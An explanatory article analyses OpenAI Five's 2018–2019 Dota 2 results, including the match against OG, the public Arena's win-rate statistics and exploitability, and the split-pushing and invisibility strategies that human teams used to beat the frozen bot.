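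The lengths of Five's major games fit this description.

| Date | Opponent | Games Five won (minutes) | Games Five lost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | Teams from OpenAI and an audience | 15, 21, 32, 24 | none |
| 5 August 2018 | The Benchmark team | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17 | 49, 39 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, Big God | none | 52, 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 49, 48, 32 | none |
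| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 24, 25, 28, 26 | none |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 17, 32, 28 | none |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 38, 21 | none |

Up to The International, every game Five won ended within 32 minutes and every game it lost took more than 35. The average win took 22 minutes and the average loss 44. Part of this gap probably comes from the opponents, since weak teams lose quickly to anyone. But Five's three games against Team Secret show the same pattern, even though the opponent was the same.

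Six weeks after The International, Five won two games against Team Lithium that each lasted more than 48 minutes, so by October it could win long games. The lengths don't show whether Five was ever far behind, and Lithium may have been easier to beat than Team Secret. After those two games, only the first game against OG lasted longer than 32 minutes.

OpenAI attributed the improvement to longer training. By April 2019, Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, up from about 10,000 at The International, and had trained with eight times as much computing power. Other changes probably helped too. Three days after the second loss, OpenAI enlarged the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million, and over the following months it gave the network new information and new actions. The April version beat the version from The International in 99.9% of games, although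 the older version had never trained on the release of Dota 2 they played.

### OG's plan

Five met OG in San Francisco on 13 April 2019. WIN.gg reports that OG chose its first line-up to exploit two supposed weaknesses in Five, a vulnerability to early ambushes and what the article calls an "inability to deal with randomness". OG presumably got this idea from the 2018 games.

The plan had three parts:

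- Topson played Riki in the middle lane. Riki is a hero who can move around invisibly, and players seldom put him there. A hero alone in the middle lane gains levels quickly, so an invisible attacker would be dangerous early.
- Ceb, then known as 7ckngMad, played Viper and cut creep waves. This means going behind the enemy's front tower and killing each wave before it reaches the fight. It slows down a group push, which relies on creeps. The creep pulling of 2017 also kept the bot's creeps away from the front, but without killing them.
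- The whole team looked for early ambushes, while Five's heroes were weak and spread across the lanes.

Player.One, a gaming news site, lists Earthshaker, Witch Doctor and Shadow Fiend as OG's other heroes. Five had Sniper, Gyrocopter, Crystal Maiden, Death Prophet and Sven. According to Berner and colleagues, the drafting program's estimate of Five's chances of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick and increased again after the second and third. The program rated Riki, OG's fourth pick, as the best choice left, but Berner and colleagues point out that humans and Five played Riki very differently. The estimate therefore assumed that Riki would be played the way Five played him, and Topson's Riki may have been better or worse.

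The plan worked at first. About five minutes in, OG killed three of Five's heroes in quick succession, and Five's estimate of its chances of winning fell. According to Player.One, Five's Gyrocopter and Sven were losing the top lane until Crystal Maiden joined them. Five also began to buy back its dead heroes immediately, which human players usually avoid so early. Brockman tweeted that this happened all the time in test games, and that the humans would laugh at the buybacks and then lose.

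Once Five started looking for team fights, it kept winning them, often with heroes who survived with very little health. At about 18 minutes it killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its whole team in the middle lane and advanced. It estimated its chance of winning at 95%. The game lasted another 20 minutes, but OG never recovered.

An analysis of both games by Dotabuff, a Dota 2 statistics site, helps explain why the ambushes stopped working. Human players mostly stay in the lane they start in, but Five's heroes moved between lanes from about level three, looking for places where they could outnumber the enemy. This constant movement also deprived ambushers of the lone targets they needed. A reader commented under the article that Riki gave Five some trouble early on but then struggled to find targets, because Five's heroes were never alone for more than a few seconds.

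Five also shared gold more evenly than a human team would, so killing one hero seldom crippled the rest. Berner and colleagues say Five had learned to give more gold to its strongest heroes, but both can be true because they compare Five with earlier versions of itself, while Dotabuff compares it with human professionals.

OG dropped the unusual tactics for the second game and did worse. Five reached the barracks, buildings inside OG's base, after 17 minutes and won in under 21. According to gwern's notes on the match, Five estimated its chances of winning at about 60% after this draft and 70% after the first, so the draft doesn't explain the quicker win.

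It's hard to say how well the match against OG tested Five. Ramadani, in *OpenAI next TI champions*, wrote that OG looked like it was having fun. One Reddit user thought the team hadn't taken the match seriously and pointed out that professionals had no reason to practise with a pool of only 17 heroes. But gwern thought OG had fought hard in the first game. Two games against a team trying untested tactics can show that Five was very strong, but they are a poor way to find its weaknesses.

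### What was still wrong in April 2019

The best-supported weakness was Five's trouble with Fissure, an Earthshaker spell. A reporter saw Five get trapped by it at the Benchmark, and Berner and colleagues say the final version still had trouble with the spell's geometry. They say this made Earthshaker a weaker hero in training games, so Five put a low value on him.

At the Benchmark, a hero controlled by Five couldn't get around another player's Fissure. The low value Five gave Earthshaker suggests that it was also bad at casting Fissure, since a hero its opponents couldn't handle would have won more training games. This weakened its drafting too, because Five judged Earthshaker by its own poor use of him and so would tend to leave him for a human team that could use him well. OG had him in the first game but lost.

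The evidence on invisibility is weaker. At the Benchmark, the humans used it to escape, and Five did little to stop them. OG's Riki used it to attack, which troubled Five only for the first few minutes. Humans deal with Riki by buying items that reveal invisible heroes nearby, and they buy more when he is winning. Five's scripted purchases couldn't adapt, and it relied on staying in groups instead. This worked against OG, but it's unclear what would have happened to a hero who had to walk somewhere alone.

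Five's ward placement had improved in at least one respect. OpenAI explained after the Benchmark that the network had originally used the same output to choose where to walk and where to place a ward, so it often dropped wards in the direction it was going. The developers then gave wards a separate output, which the final version kept. I have found no similar complaint from 2019.

Nobody knew whether Five could still be beaten in a long game. gwern asked whether it had learned long-term strategy, or had become so good early in the game that OG couldn't try the stalling that worked at The International. Another user replied that this hardly mattered, because Five could learn the late game if OpenAI trained it for that. But an opponent who reached the late game would face the bot as it was, including its habit of buying back early. In a blog post the day after the match, Irpan (2019) thought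 early buybacks might have some value, or that the bot might just be playing strangely. Early buybacks could well hurt Five in a longer game if it needed to buy back again and couldn't.

The rules also helped Five here. Players normally answer a group push with a split-push, which means attacking lanes where the enemy is absent and leaving before the enemy's group arrives. A Reddit user noted that the fast-moving heroes best suited to this weren't among the 17 available. A Dotabuff reader made a similar point about Keeper of the Light, who can kill creep waves from far away and, the reader thought, could hold off Five's pushes almost alone. These are opinions about games that never took place, but OG hadn't tried split-pushing, and the hero pool made it harder.

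gwern thought the online event five days later would be a better test than OG had been. If players all over the world, sharing what they learned, couldn't drag Five into a long game or beat it with a trick, he would conclude that it really was that good.

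## How often did the public beat OpenAI Five, and what does that measure?

The public online event ran from 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 18 April 2019 until just before midnight that Sunday. In those 78 hours, human teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five and won 42, or 0.58%. That rate is an average over everyone who played, from casual players to professionals, so it doesn't show that a single team won ten of the 42 games.

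### The Arena

OpenAI held the event, called OpenAI Five Arena, to find out whether "creative or out-of-distribution play" (play unlike anything in the training games) could beat Five consistently. Berner and colleagues explain that beating OG hadn't settled how Five would handle other strategies people might try, since machine-learning systems often behave badly in unfamiliar situations. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had known that clever strategies would work against its one-on-one bot but didn't know how far this was true of Five.

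Players linked an account on Steam, Valve's games platform, to the Arena's website and requested a server. In competitive mode, five humans played against Five, with both sides drafting from the usual 17 heroes. In cooperative mode, humans controlled some of a team's heroes and Five controlled the rest. OpenAI hadn't trained Five to play with humans and was surprised by how well it did.

Cooperative mode was much more popular than competitive mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reprints OpenAI's tally of 35,466 cooperative games, almost five times the number of competitive ones. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives a total of 42,729 games across both modes. Only about 7,000 of the Arena games tested whether a human team could beat Five.

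### A frozen opponent

Five did not learn from any of these games. nadipity, an OpenAI developer who hosted a question-and-answer thread on Reddit during the event, relayed a colleague's explanation that people were playing a fixed copy of the network, exported from the training system a few days earlier. Training continued separately, with Five playing against itself. The developers could have switched to a newer copy, but they expected the improvement to be too small to justify the risk of something going wrong.

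Adding the Arena games to the training wouldn't have changed much either, because they would have been a tiny share of the millions of games Five played against itself. GamesBeat reports that humans played for a total of 10.7 years across both modes, about as much as Five played in 12 minutes of training.

Press reports disagreed about whether the bots were learning during the Arena. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* correctly reported that OpenAI had turned learning off. Packt Hub, a technology site, quoted a player who wrote that the bots were locked while humans were learning, but then wrongly told its readers that the bots were "continually learning". Packt Hub may have been thinking of the separate training run.

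Unlike the one-on-one bot of 2017, Five seems to have stayed the same throughout the event, so it makes sense to add everyone's games together. An unchanging bot also helped the humans, because a plan that worked once could work again, so players compared notes on Reddit and the chat service Discord.

### Counting the wins

Berner and colleagues count 3,193 teams, of which 29 won at least once. Five's 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Many left when they were losing, and some left straight after the draft because they didn't like their heroes. Five never abandons a game, so OpenAI counted all of these as wins, although it acknowledged that a few players probably left for technical or personal reasons.

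Excluding abandoned games, Five lost 42 of 4,117 games, or 1.02%. The fairest figure is probably between this and 0.58%. Games that teams left midway should count, because most of those teams would have gone on to lose, but games that ended at the draft are no evidence of how well Five played.

Two other counts together give a rate for people rather than games. GamesBeat says 115 players were on winning teams, and WIN.gg says 15,019 people played in competitive mode.

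| What is counted | Human wins or winners | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All competitive games | 42 | 7,257 | 0.58% |
| Games played to the end | 42 | 4,117 | 1.02% |
| Teams with at least one win | 29 | 3,193 | 0.91% |
| Players with at least one win | 115 | 15,019 | 0.77% |

All four rates are about 1% or less, but they measure different things, and people often confused them. GamesBeat's headline and one sentence in the paper both say Five defeated 99.4% of players, but 99.4% is the share of games it won. WIN.gg reported the 42 games as 42 teams.

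According to GamesBeat, human players first won in game 459, six hours and nine minutes after the opening. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in about 45 minutes, with 34 kills to Five's 24. ONE Esports, an esports news site, mentions allegations that the human players had cheated but gives no details. According to WIN.gg, only three teams had won by the time Five had played 1,000 games.

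Sputnik's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019), a second-hand report based on an article in the technology outlet Motherboard, gives a count from partway through the event. On 20 April, Five had won 1,923 games and lost nine, each to a different team. Greg Brockman said that nobody had yet beaten it twice in a row, so every winning streak against it must have come later.

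Comparing this count with the final one gives a rough idea of whether the public was getting better. Five lost 0.47% of the first 1,932 games and 0.62% of the remaining 5,325, or 33 games. But according to Engadget, one team won ten games and three others each won three in a row, which accounts for 19 of those 33 losses. The other 14 are 0.26% of the later games. So a few teams seem to have learned how to beat Five, while everyone else did no better than before and possibly worse. The comparison assumes that the count on 20 April treated abandoned games the same way as the final one, which Sputnik doesn't specify.

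### Which teams won more than once?

The published counts of repeat winners are slightly inconsistent. If 29 teams shared 42 wins, 13 of those wins were repeats. But Engadget reports that one team won ten times and three teams won three times each, which would make 15 repeats (nine plus six).

GamesBeat reported that four teams won two games in a row, three teams won three, and one won ten. The total is smallest if these groups overlap, so that the ten-win team is one of the three and those three are among the four. Even then, the wins after each team's first come to 9 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 14, which is one too many.

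The Verge's *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI's Dota 2 gods* reported that only 22 teams won. That would leave 20 wins beyond each team's first, enough for either account. But 22 teams of five would include at most 110 players, and GamesBeat counted 115 winners.

Substitutes could explain all of this. If the 22 teams used five substitutes between them, that would make 115 people. If OpenAI later counted each different set of five players as a separate team, the number of winning teams could have risen to 29, and some streaks would have been split between two teams. But the total number of teams should then have risen too, and The Verge and the paper both give it as 3,193.

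One of the numbers may be wrong. OpenAI's tallies also disagree on how many people took part. Its tweet after the event gives 30,937, while the paper includes thanks to 39,356 people. WIN.gg's figures for the two modes add up to 33,708, which is too few to match the paper's figure even if nobody played both. The paper's figure may include people who signed up but never finished a game.

The paper is the better source for the number of winning teams, because OpenAI's researchers wrote it and had months to check it. The exact number matters little for judging how beatable Five was. In every account, one team won far more often than the rest, and at least one other team won three times in a row.

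### Why the average isn't enough

OpenAI's question was how far Five was exploitable. In game theory, exploitability has a precise meaning: how far the best possible opponent's win rate against a policy exceeds an even result. With π for the policy and σ for an opponent, the formula is

exploitability(π) = max over all σ of P(σ beats π) − 1/2

To work this out, one would keep π fixed, have every possible opponent play it very many times, take the highest win rate, and subtract a half. Each opponent would play half its games from each side of the map, since the sides aren't quite equal. One of OpenAI's developers wrote in nadipity's thread that the Radiant side won 55–56% of Five's games against itself when both teams had the same heroes.

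Exploitability can't be below 0, because a copy of the policy would win half its games against the original. A score of 0 means that no opponent can win more than half its games against the policy, and a score of 1/2 means that some opponent always wins.

The Arena's 0.58% is an average of many teams' win rates, weighted by how many games each team played, while exploitability depends only on the highest one. Suppose that 1,000 teams play seven games each and win 42 games between them, which is an average of 0.6%. This could happen in two very different ways:

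- Every team has a 0.6% chance of winning each game, and the 42 wins are spread around by luck. Nobody at the event knows how to beat the bot.
- Six teams win all seven of their games, and the other 994 never win. Six teams know exactly how to beat the bot, and its exploitability is close to the maximum.

The average also depends on who chose to play. If twice as many beginners had entered and lost, Five's loss rate would have fallen even if it played no better.

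Brockman used an average in the same way when people said that Five's Arena losses showed it couldn't adapt. In a reply quoted by Packt Hub, he contrasted losing every game to professional teams at The International with losing "0.7% vs the entire Internet", presumably the share when he wrote. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Five was weak, but the critics' point was that a frozen bot can't respond when an opponent finds something that works, and the average hides the few teams that found such a strategy.

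OpenAI has published a much better estimate of Five's exploitability, though it didn't describe it as one. After the Arena, OpenAI used the final version of its software to train a second bot, Rerun, from scratch. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun won more than 98% of its games against Five. Rerun counts as a possible opponent, so Five's exploitability was at least 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5.

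This number is less alarming than it looks, because Rerun was probably a better player all round and no human could have copied what it did. The formula treats a stronger player and a trick the same way if they win equally often. The Arena could test whether humans could find a winning method within four days, and the best evidence on that is the team with ten wins.

### Ten wins in a row

Engadget and GamesBeat report that one team won ten games. ONE Esports and WIN.gg describe the ten wins as a streak. If the wins were consecutive, we can estimate how good the team was.

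Luck can't explain the repeated wins, so the teams that achieved them must have been much better against Five than the average entrant. If every team had a 0.58% chance in every game, the probability of winning ten particular games in a row would be about 4 in 10²³. Even a streak of three would be surprising. The probability of winning three particular games in a row would be about 1 in 5 million, and a streak could have started at no more than 7,257 points, so the chance of seeing one anywhere in the Arena would have been less than 1 in 700.

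How much better? Call the team's true win rate against Five *p*, and assume for now that it played exactly ten games and won them all. The probability of this is *p*¹⁰. A team that wins half its games would manage it about once in 1,000 attempts, and a team that wins 90% would manage it about a third of the time. The usual way to set a lower limit is to find the win rate at which the result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

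*p*¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

With 95% confidence, the team would beat Five in at least 74% of games, so Five's exploitability would be at least 0.24 based on this one human team.

That is too generous, because the team probably played more than ten games, and playing more games gives a team more chances to win ten in a row. A team with a true win rate of 59% would have about a 5% chance of doing so at some point in 30 games. Over 60 games, a team with a 54% win rate would have about the same chance.

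A team probably couldn't have played many more than 60 games. GamesBeat reports that the most persistent player spent nearly 30 hours in the Arena, and 30 hours is enough for 60 half-hour games. The games that humans won against Five usually lasted longer than that. So the lower limit could be anywhere from 54% to the original 74%, depending on how many games the team played, which none of the reports mention. Since even 54% is more than half, this team would probably have been the favourite in its next game against Five, which had just beaten the world champions.

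The calculation treats *p* as fixed, but the team's chances must have improved as it learned. The streak came in the second half of the event, when players had already studied Five for a day or more. If the team settled on a method and then won ten games in a row with it, the 74% limit may be about right for that method, and the earlier losses helped the team find it. ONE Esports reports that the team used the same split-pushing plan throughout.

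If the ten wins weren't consecutive, the evidence is much weaker. Ten wins in 30 games, for example, would be a 33% win rate, which is still far above 0.58% but wouldn't show that anyone could beat Five more than half the time.

GamesBeat also reports a 24% win rate for teams that won at least once. Assuming this is their combined record, these teams played about 175 games. The 24% figure isn't a reliable measure of how strong a good human team typically was, because it leaves out teams that never won. A team that got lucky in one of its four games is included with a 25% win rate, while an equally good team that lost all four is excluded.

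### Did anyone find an easy exploit?

Before the Arena opened, Irpan predicted that somebody would "figure out a cheese strategy" that Five had trouble with. A cheese strategy is an unusual plan that works mainly because the opponent doesn't know how to answer it. He pointed out that visitors to The International had found several against the one-on-one bot. He also thought the number of people trying would matter more than their skill, and joked that a million teams rated 3,000 MMR would have to win eventually. He allowed that Five might simply be too good.

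N0tail of OG made a different prediction after losing to Five. In an interview that Irpan quotes, he said that his team would certainly win at least one game out of five, and that after 50 games it would win "very very reliably". He thought a team could exploit flaws in how Five handled vision.

After the event, Brockman said that the Dota community had teamed up and catalogued every weakness, but that "no one was able to find the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" found in ordinary hand-coded game bots. He had said earlier that he wanted to know whether top teams could learn to beat Five consistently, and whether exploits would let even low-ranked teams win.

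The results support him on low-ranked teams. The 115 winners had an average solo rating of 6,500, far above a typical player's, and 63% of them held Immortal, the highest rank in the game. If there had been a trick as easy as creep pulling, it should have spread through Reddit and Discord within a day and ordinary teams should have started winning, but the rate of single wins didn't rise. In 2017, visitors won perhaps 5% of their games against the one-on-one bot in a single evening, roughly nine times the public's rate against Five.

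Nobody seems to have published the ratings of the people who lost, so it isn't possible to calculate how much a team's chances improved with skill. If most entrants were already very good, the winners' average rating of 6,500 would be weaker evidence that skill helped. The average also doesn't show the spread among winners. About 43 of them (37%) weren't Immortal, and they may have been strong players just below that rank or much weaker players with very good teammates.

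Teams also had little time to experiment. They played 2.3 games each on average, and 43% of all games ended when the humans gave up. A one-on-one game usually takes minutes, while a full game against Five took most of an hour if the humans were doing well. Even the keenest team could fit in only a few dozen games to learn Five's habits, invent a plan and practise it. The streaks started only in the second half of the event, so it isn't clear what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the Arena open for a month.

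Irpan was right that somebody would find a strategy Five couldn't handle, but wrong about who, because skill mattered a great deal and 3,000-rated teams did not beat Five in large numbers. N0tail's prediction looks better. Almost no team had time for the 50 games in his prediction, but at least one learned to win repeatedly in fewer than that, or not many more.

Brockman also asked whether top teams could learn to beat Five consistently, and the ten-win team is evidence that at least one could. He still concluded that the Arena gave OpenAI more confidence that the AI systems it deployed in future could be made "robust and hard to subvert". That conclusion goes further than the results support. Five was hard to beat for people who played it two or three times, but someone who wants to subvert a system can keep trying and needs only one method that works. The Arena's most successful team found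 one in under four days, and the bot had no way to stop them from using it again.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

According to Sputnik, Brockman told Motherboard that nobody had ever run an experiment like this one. As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published a comparable test of a game bot, in which anyone could play against a frozen policy, players knew they were facing a bot and tried to exploit its weaknesses, and the developer counted every game.

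The closest comparison is probably AlphaStar, a program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. It played on the game's public ladder in the summer of 2019 and had reached Grandmaster, the top league, by August. But it used anonymous accounts, so its opponents couldn't study its habits between games or plan against it together.

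## What did the winning teams do in the 2019 Arena?

Most winning teams seem to have avoided fighting Five on even terms. They collected gold, attacked undefended buildings and took advantage of situations it handled badly. The details are much less certain. Berner and colleagues count Five's losses in their paper but don't describe how the human teams won. In nadipity's Reddit thread, the developer Jonathan Raiman said OpenAI planned to release replay files and a follow-up post on the results, including hero choices. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that analysis, so this section relies on a few press reports and what OpenAI staff said at the time.

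### Which teams won?

The first win, by the Thai professional team Alpha Red, is the best documented. Vice's *We Will Win*, the Motherboard article that Sputnik drew on, came out during the Arena. Both *We Will Win* and ONE Esports name Alpha Red but leave out the time of the game. GamesBeat reports the time without naming the team.

Six hours and nine minutes after the Arena opened, it was just past midnight in San Francisco and just past two in the afternoon in Thailand, a likely time for a Thai team to be playing.

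ONE Esports mentions cheating allegations straight after Alpha Red's win, but its phrase "from the human players' side" doesn't make clear who accused whom, or over which game. The allegations probably stem from one of the nine wins recorded when Vice reported on the Arena. That win was under investigation because the leaderboard showed a single player winning in seven minutes.

That can't have been Alpha Red's 45-minute game. A lone hero would have had to destroy a whole lane of towers, the two towers guarding the Ancient and the Ancient itself in seven minutes, against five opponents. A server fault or cheating is a much more likely explanation than a brilliant strategy. Nobody seems to have published the outcome of the investigation, so it is unclear whether the final count of 42 includes this game. The reports contain no evidence that Alpha Red cheated.

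Vice also identifies Niklas "Wagamama" Högström, a Swedish player who said that the bots were locked while humans were learning. Packt Hub quoted this line without naming him. Vice lists his game among those that other players learned from, and its wording implies that his team won.

No report names the team with ten wins, its players or its heroes, and only ONE Esports describes how it played. The article doesn't quote a team member or cite a replay, and it gets at least one figure wrong, giving 34,466 cooperative games where OpenAI's tally has 35,466. Its description of the strategy is specific and plausible, but nothing confirms it directly.

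### Avoiding a fair fight

Greg Brockman told Vice that, in general, people were winning by using every weakness they could find, building up resources gradually and, most importantly, making sure to "never engage Five in a fair fight". He said some of the weaknesses came from the few parts of Five that OpenAI had scripted.

Brockman said this before anyone had beaten Five twice in a row, so he can't have been describing the team that later won ten in a row. His account still matches ONE Esports' later description of that team. It also matches the 2018 games, in which paiN Gaming and Big God survived Five's early attacks and won late.

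There was probably more than one way to beat Five. According to ONE Esports, the team that won ten games stayed out of team fights. Alpha Red seems to have played differently. Its game had 58 kills in 45 minutes, and Alpha Red got most of them. It may have caught Five's heroes when they were outnumbered, or won ordinary team fights once its own heroes had enough gold, but the score doesn't show which.

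### Why split-pushing can beat a group of five

ONE Esports says the ten-win team won by consistently split-pushing. Vice reports that players had already concluded from Wagamama's game that Five handled split-pushing badly, and a user in nadipity's thread listed it among Five's known weaknesses. These accounts may not be independent, since players were sharing notes on Reddit and Discord.

The strategy makes use of the fact that five heroes who move together can attack or defend only one place at a time. It works like this:

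1. Five's heroes gather in one lane to destroy a tower, which leaves the other two lanes without any of its heroes.
2. In those lanes, human players kill Five's creeps. Their own wave then has nothing to stop it and walks on to Five's tower.
3. The players attack the tower while the creeps draw its fire.
4. Five has to respond. If its whole group comes back, it gives up its own attack. If one hero comes back, the players may outnumber it. If nobody does, the tower falls.
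5. The players leave before a larger group arrives, and attack somewhere else.

Five's group has to give up its attack to come back, while the players lose only a few seconds by leaving, so the players can gain from the exchange even if they would lose every five-on-five fight.

The numbers in this example are invented because no published replay shows the actual exchanges. Suppose Five's group can destroy a tower in one minute, but only with creeps alongside it, and two humans need two minutes. One pair of humans goes to the top lane and another to the bottom, while the fifth player slips behind Five's group in the middle and kills each new wave of creeps before it reaches the group.

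| Minutes | Five's group | Human players | Towers Five has destroyed | Towers the humans have destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Destroys the middle tier 1 tower | Start on the top and bottom tier 1 towers | 1 | 0 |
| 1–2 | Reaches the middle tier 2 tower without creeps and waits | Finish both tier 1 towers | 1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | Goes to defend the top lane | Top pair leaves; bottom pair destroys the bottom tier 2 tower | 1 | 3 |
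| 4–6 | Crosses to defend the bottom lane | Bottom pair leaves; top pair returns and destroys the top tier 2 tower | 1 | 4 |

The fifth player, who kills the middle waves, matters most. If nobody killed those waves and Five ignored the other lanes, it would destroy the three middle towers in three minutes, the two towers at the Ancient in two more, and the Ancient itself in the sixth. The humans would lose even though they had destroyed all six towers in the other lanes by then.

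ONE Esports says the ten-win team cut creep waves because of backdoor protection, a Dota 2 rule that makes buildings deeper in a team's territory much tougher when no enemy creeps are near them. Without creeps, Five's heroes had to attack a tower that was shooting at them and that they could barely damage. The rule also applied to the humans, who had to bring a creep wave whenever they attacked Five's base.

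The illustration leaves out town portal scrolls, which let a hero teleport to a friendly building after a few seconds. Human teams use them to answer a split-push, sending one or two defenders while everyone else keeps attacking. Five's heroes could teleport too, so splitting up alone shouldn't have beaten it. For the plan to work ten times, Five must have responded badly, perhaps by coming back too late or with the wrong number of heroes.

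The first game against OG, which Berner and colleagues analysed in detail, offers some evidence that opponents could draw Five away from an objective. All five of Five's heroes were attacking OG's tier 2 tower in the middle lane. Just before it fell, a few of OG's heroes arrived to save it, and most of Five's heroes chased them well away from it. Chasing may have been right in that position, and Five won the game. But chasing like this would help an opposing team that wanted to buy time for its teammates in another lane.

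Earlier in the same game, two of Five's heroes attacked OG's tier 1 tower in the bottom lane until OG's heroes drove them off. Half a minute later, Five's creeps destroyed the tower on their own. Split-pushers rely on creeps in the same way. A hero can damage a tower, leave safely and let the next wave finish it.

A spectator in nadipity's thread who had watched games that humans won thought Five only reacted to what it could see. He said it didn't suspect an ambush when enemies went missing, and didn't set a trap for a hero who kept returning to the same lane. A developer answered that it was hard to compare Five's play with human reasoning. Raiman also said in the thread that Five committed to attacking particular towers 60 to 90 seconds in advance, which is evidence that it planned its own attacks. But defending against split-pushing requires predicting where the enemy will go next, and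 nobody in the thread offered evidence that Five could do this.

A commenter in gwern's thread had argued that the 17-hero pool lacked the fast-moving heroes that suit split-pushing. If so, the ten-win team managed without them, and may have used invisibility instead.

### Invisibility

A player who attacks a lane alone risks getting caught. According to ONE Esports, the ten-win team used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and then run away. It's unclear from the article whether the players used Riki, who was in the hero pool, or bought items that make a hero invisible for a few seconds. OG had used Riki to start fights, and Five dealt with that by keeping its heroes together. Staying together doesn't help against an invisible hero who avoids fights and attacks a tower in another lane.

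The usual counters to invisible heroes include a type of ward that reveals them. Scripts controlled when Five bought wards, and its network controlled how it used them. A player in nadipity's thread asked why Five would place four wards on the same spot. The developers suspected it was emptying its item slots to make room for something more valuable. It's unclear from the thread which type of ward these were, but four of either type on one spot reveal little more than one does.

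One developer added that he was "pretty sure" Five had placed wards much better at the Benchmark in August 2018. If he was right, giving Five a separate output for wards after that match hadn't solved the problem. Badly placed wards would also have made split-pushing easier, because Five would have seen fewer attackers coming.

OpenAI didn't dispute that Five handled invisibility poorly. In a tweet quoted by ONE Esports, Brockman called the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but he listed invisibility among the things Five could still learn. Five's trouble with invisibility is well established, but the claim that it helped anyone win in the Arena rests on ONE Esports's account of a single team.

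### Spells that Five couldn't see

Five also dealt badly with spells that block or cover an area of ground. A player in nadipity's thread explained that the bots had no data on the location of Shrapnel, a Sniper spell that damages and slows enemies inside a circle. Five's heroes would walk into the circle, lose health and walk out again. Similarly, they discovered Earthshaker's Fissure, which blocks movement, when they tried to walk somewhere and their path changed. A developer agreed and said the team had inevitably forgotten to include some information. The missing data probably explains why a hero stood still behind a Fissure at the Benchmark.

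OpenAI had worked on this kind of problem before. Berner and colleagues list a January 2019 change that gave the network better information about area effects. This change evidently didn't cover everything, since the developer still agreed with the player's description three months later.

Sniper's Shrapnel could have helped a team that wanted to split-push. He can cast it from far away, and it damages creeps as well as heroes, so one player could slow down Five's group and weaken its wave while the other four attacked elsewhere. But Five valued Sniper highly in the draft, so a human team would probably have had to pick him early. Earthshaker was easier to get because Five underrated him.

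No report links a particular Arena win to either spell. The closest is a Reddit user's remark that Five was "apparently" bad against Shrapnel and similar spells. A developer confirmed the gap, but its effect on results is a guess.

### Towers, barracks and the Ancient

Five made some mistakes that would have helped a team trading buildings with it. Vice reports that in Wagamama's game the bots never tried to "deny" their towers. A team can attack its own tower once the tower is nearly dead, and landing the final blow reduces the gold the enemy gets. Five didn't do this, so its opponents collected the full reward for every tower. Vice cautions that this was one team's experience, but the mistake would have mattered most against a team whose whole plan was to destroy towers.

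The developers described two more habits in nadipity's thread. Five seemed to attack the wrong barracks first, choosing the one whose destruction strengthens its ranged creeps over the one whose destruction strengthens its melee creeps, which human players consider more valuable. The developer who mentioned this allowed a small chance that the humans were wrong. Five also played differently depending on which corner of the map it started in. When it played as Dire, the team in the top-right corner, it put too much priority on destroying one outer tower. Opponents who noticed could have given up that tower and taken others in the meantime, though nobody reports a team doing this.

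Five's worst mistake came at the end of the game, when, according to ONE Esports, it didn't react quickly enough to protect its own Ancient. The ten-win team bought items that did extra damage to buildings so they could destroy the Ancient, once it was exposed, before Five responded.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Ancient has 4,500 health and three heroes together do 75 damage to it per second. They need 60 seconds to destroy it, or about 41 if their items raise the damage to 110 per second. If Five's heroes take 50 seconds to get back and defend, the attackers win only with the items. The trick relies on this slow response, because human defenders would normally teleport back within seconds and either win the fight or delay the attackers.

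A team could win this way while Five still had the stronger heroes. Like the visitors who pulled creeps in 2017, the players attacked the building that they could win by destroying, instead of fighting the opponent defending it.

### Playing the same plan again

WIN.gg reports that human teams repeated whatever had worked best for them because Five wasn't learning. Five used the same network in every game, whereas most human opponents would have changed something after losing to a split-push. They might have picked Riki themselves, kept a hero at home or bought more items to reveal invisible attackers. According to nadipity, humans had the advantages of learning from game to game and knowing they were playing an AI.

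A team that had won with a good match-up could probably also recreate it by repeating its draft. Five's drafting program worked from fixed win estimates, so a team that made the same picks in the same order from the same side should have got the same replies.

Five's scripted purchases were also fairly predictable, although a developer in the thread said the bots had some influence on which item build came up in a game. A team that had played a line-up once would have had a good idea of which items Five's heroes would carry the next time.

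The games wouldn't have been identical, because Five's actions were partly random and small differences in a fight can lead to very different games. A human plan therefore had to work against Five's general habits, since memorising a sequence of moves wouldn't have been enough. Split-pushing suits this well because it exploits a habit that comes up many times in every game.

### How much was strategy, and how much was strength?

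The winners' average solo rating of 6,500 put them far above most players. In a post quoted in gwern's thread, OpenAI put 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. GamesBeat also describes the Immortal players among the winners as "with a rank of 500". The wording is unclear, but it probably refers to their average place on the leaderboard for that top group.

These figures may be incomplete. When asked about team ratings and win rates in nadipity's thread, a developer replied that OpenAI had access only to public data. Also, a solo rating measures how well someone plays with strangers, so five friends who had practised together for years could be much better as a team than other players with the same ratings, and split-pushing needs a lot of coordination.

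Strength alone doesn't explain the ten wins, though. Between October 2018 and the match against OG, Five won all 12 games it played against four strong teams. If those teams had a 22% chance of winning each game, they would lose all 12 about 5% of the time. So 22% is a reasonable upper limit for how often a strong team could beat Five without much practice against it. At that rate, the chance of winning ten particular games in a row is about 1 in 4 million.

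The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI kept training Five between those matches and the strong teams had little reason to master a 17-hero version of the game. But Five was improving, so the earlier games should, if anything, have been easier to win than the Arena games. Unless the ten-win team was far better than all four of those teams, it must have learned something about Five in particular.

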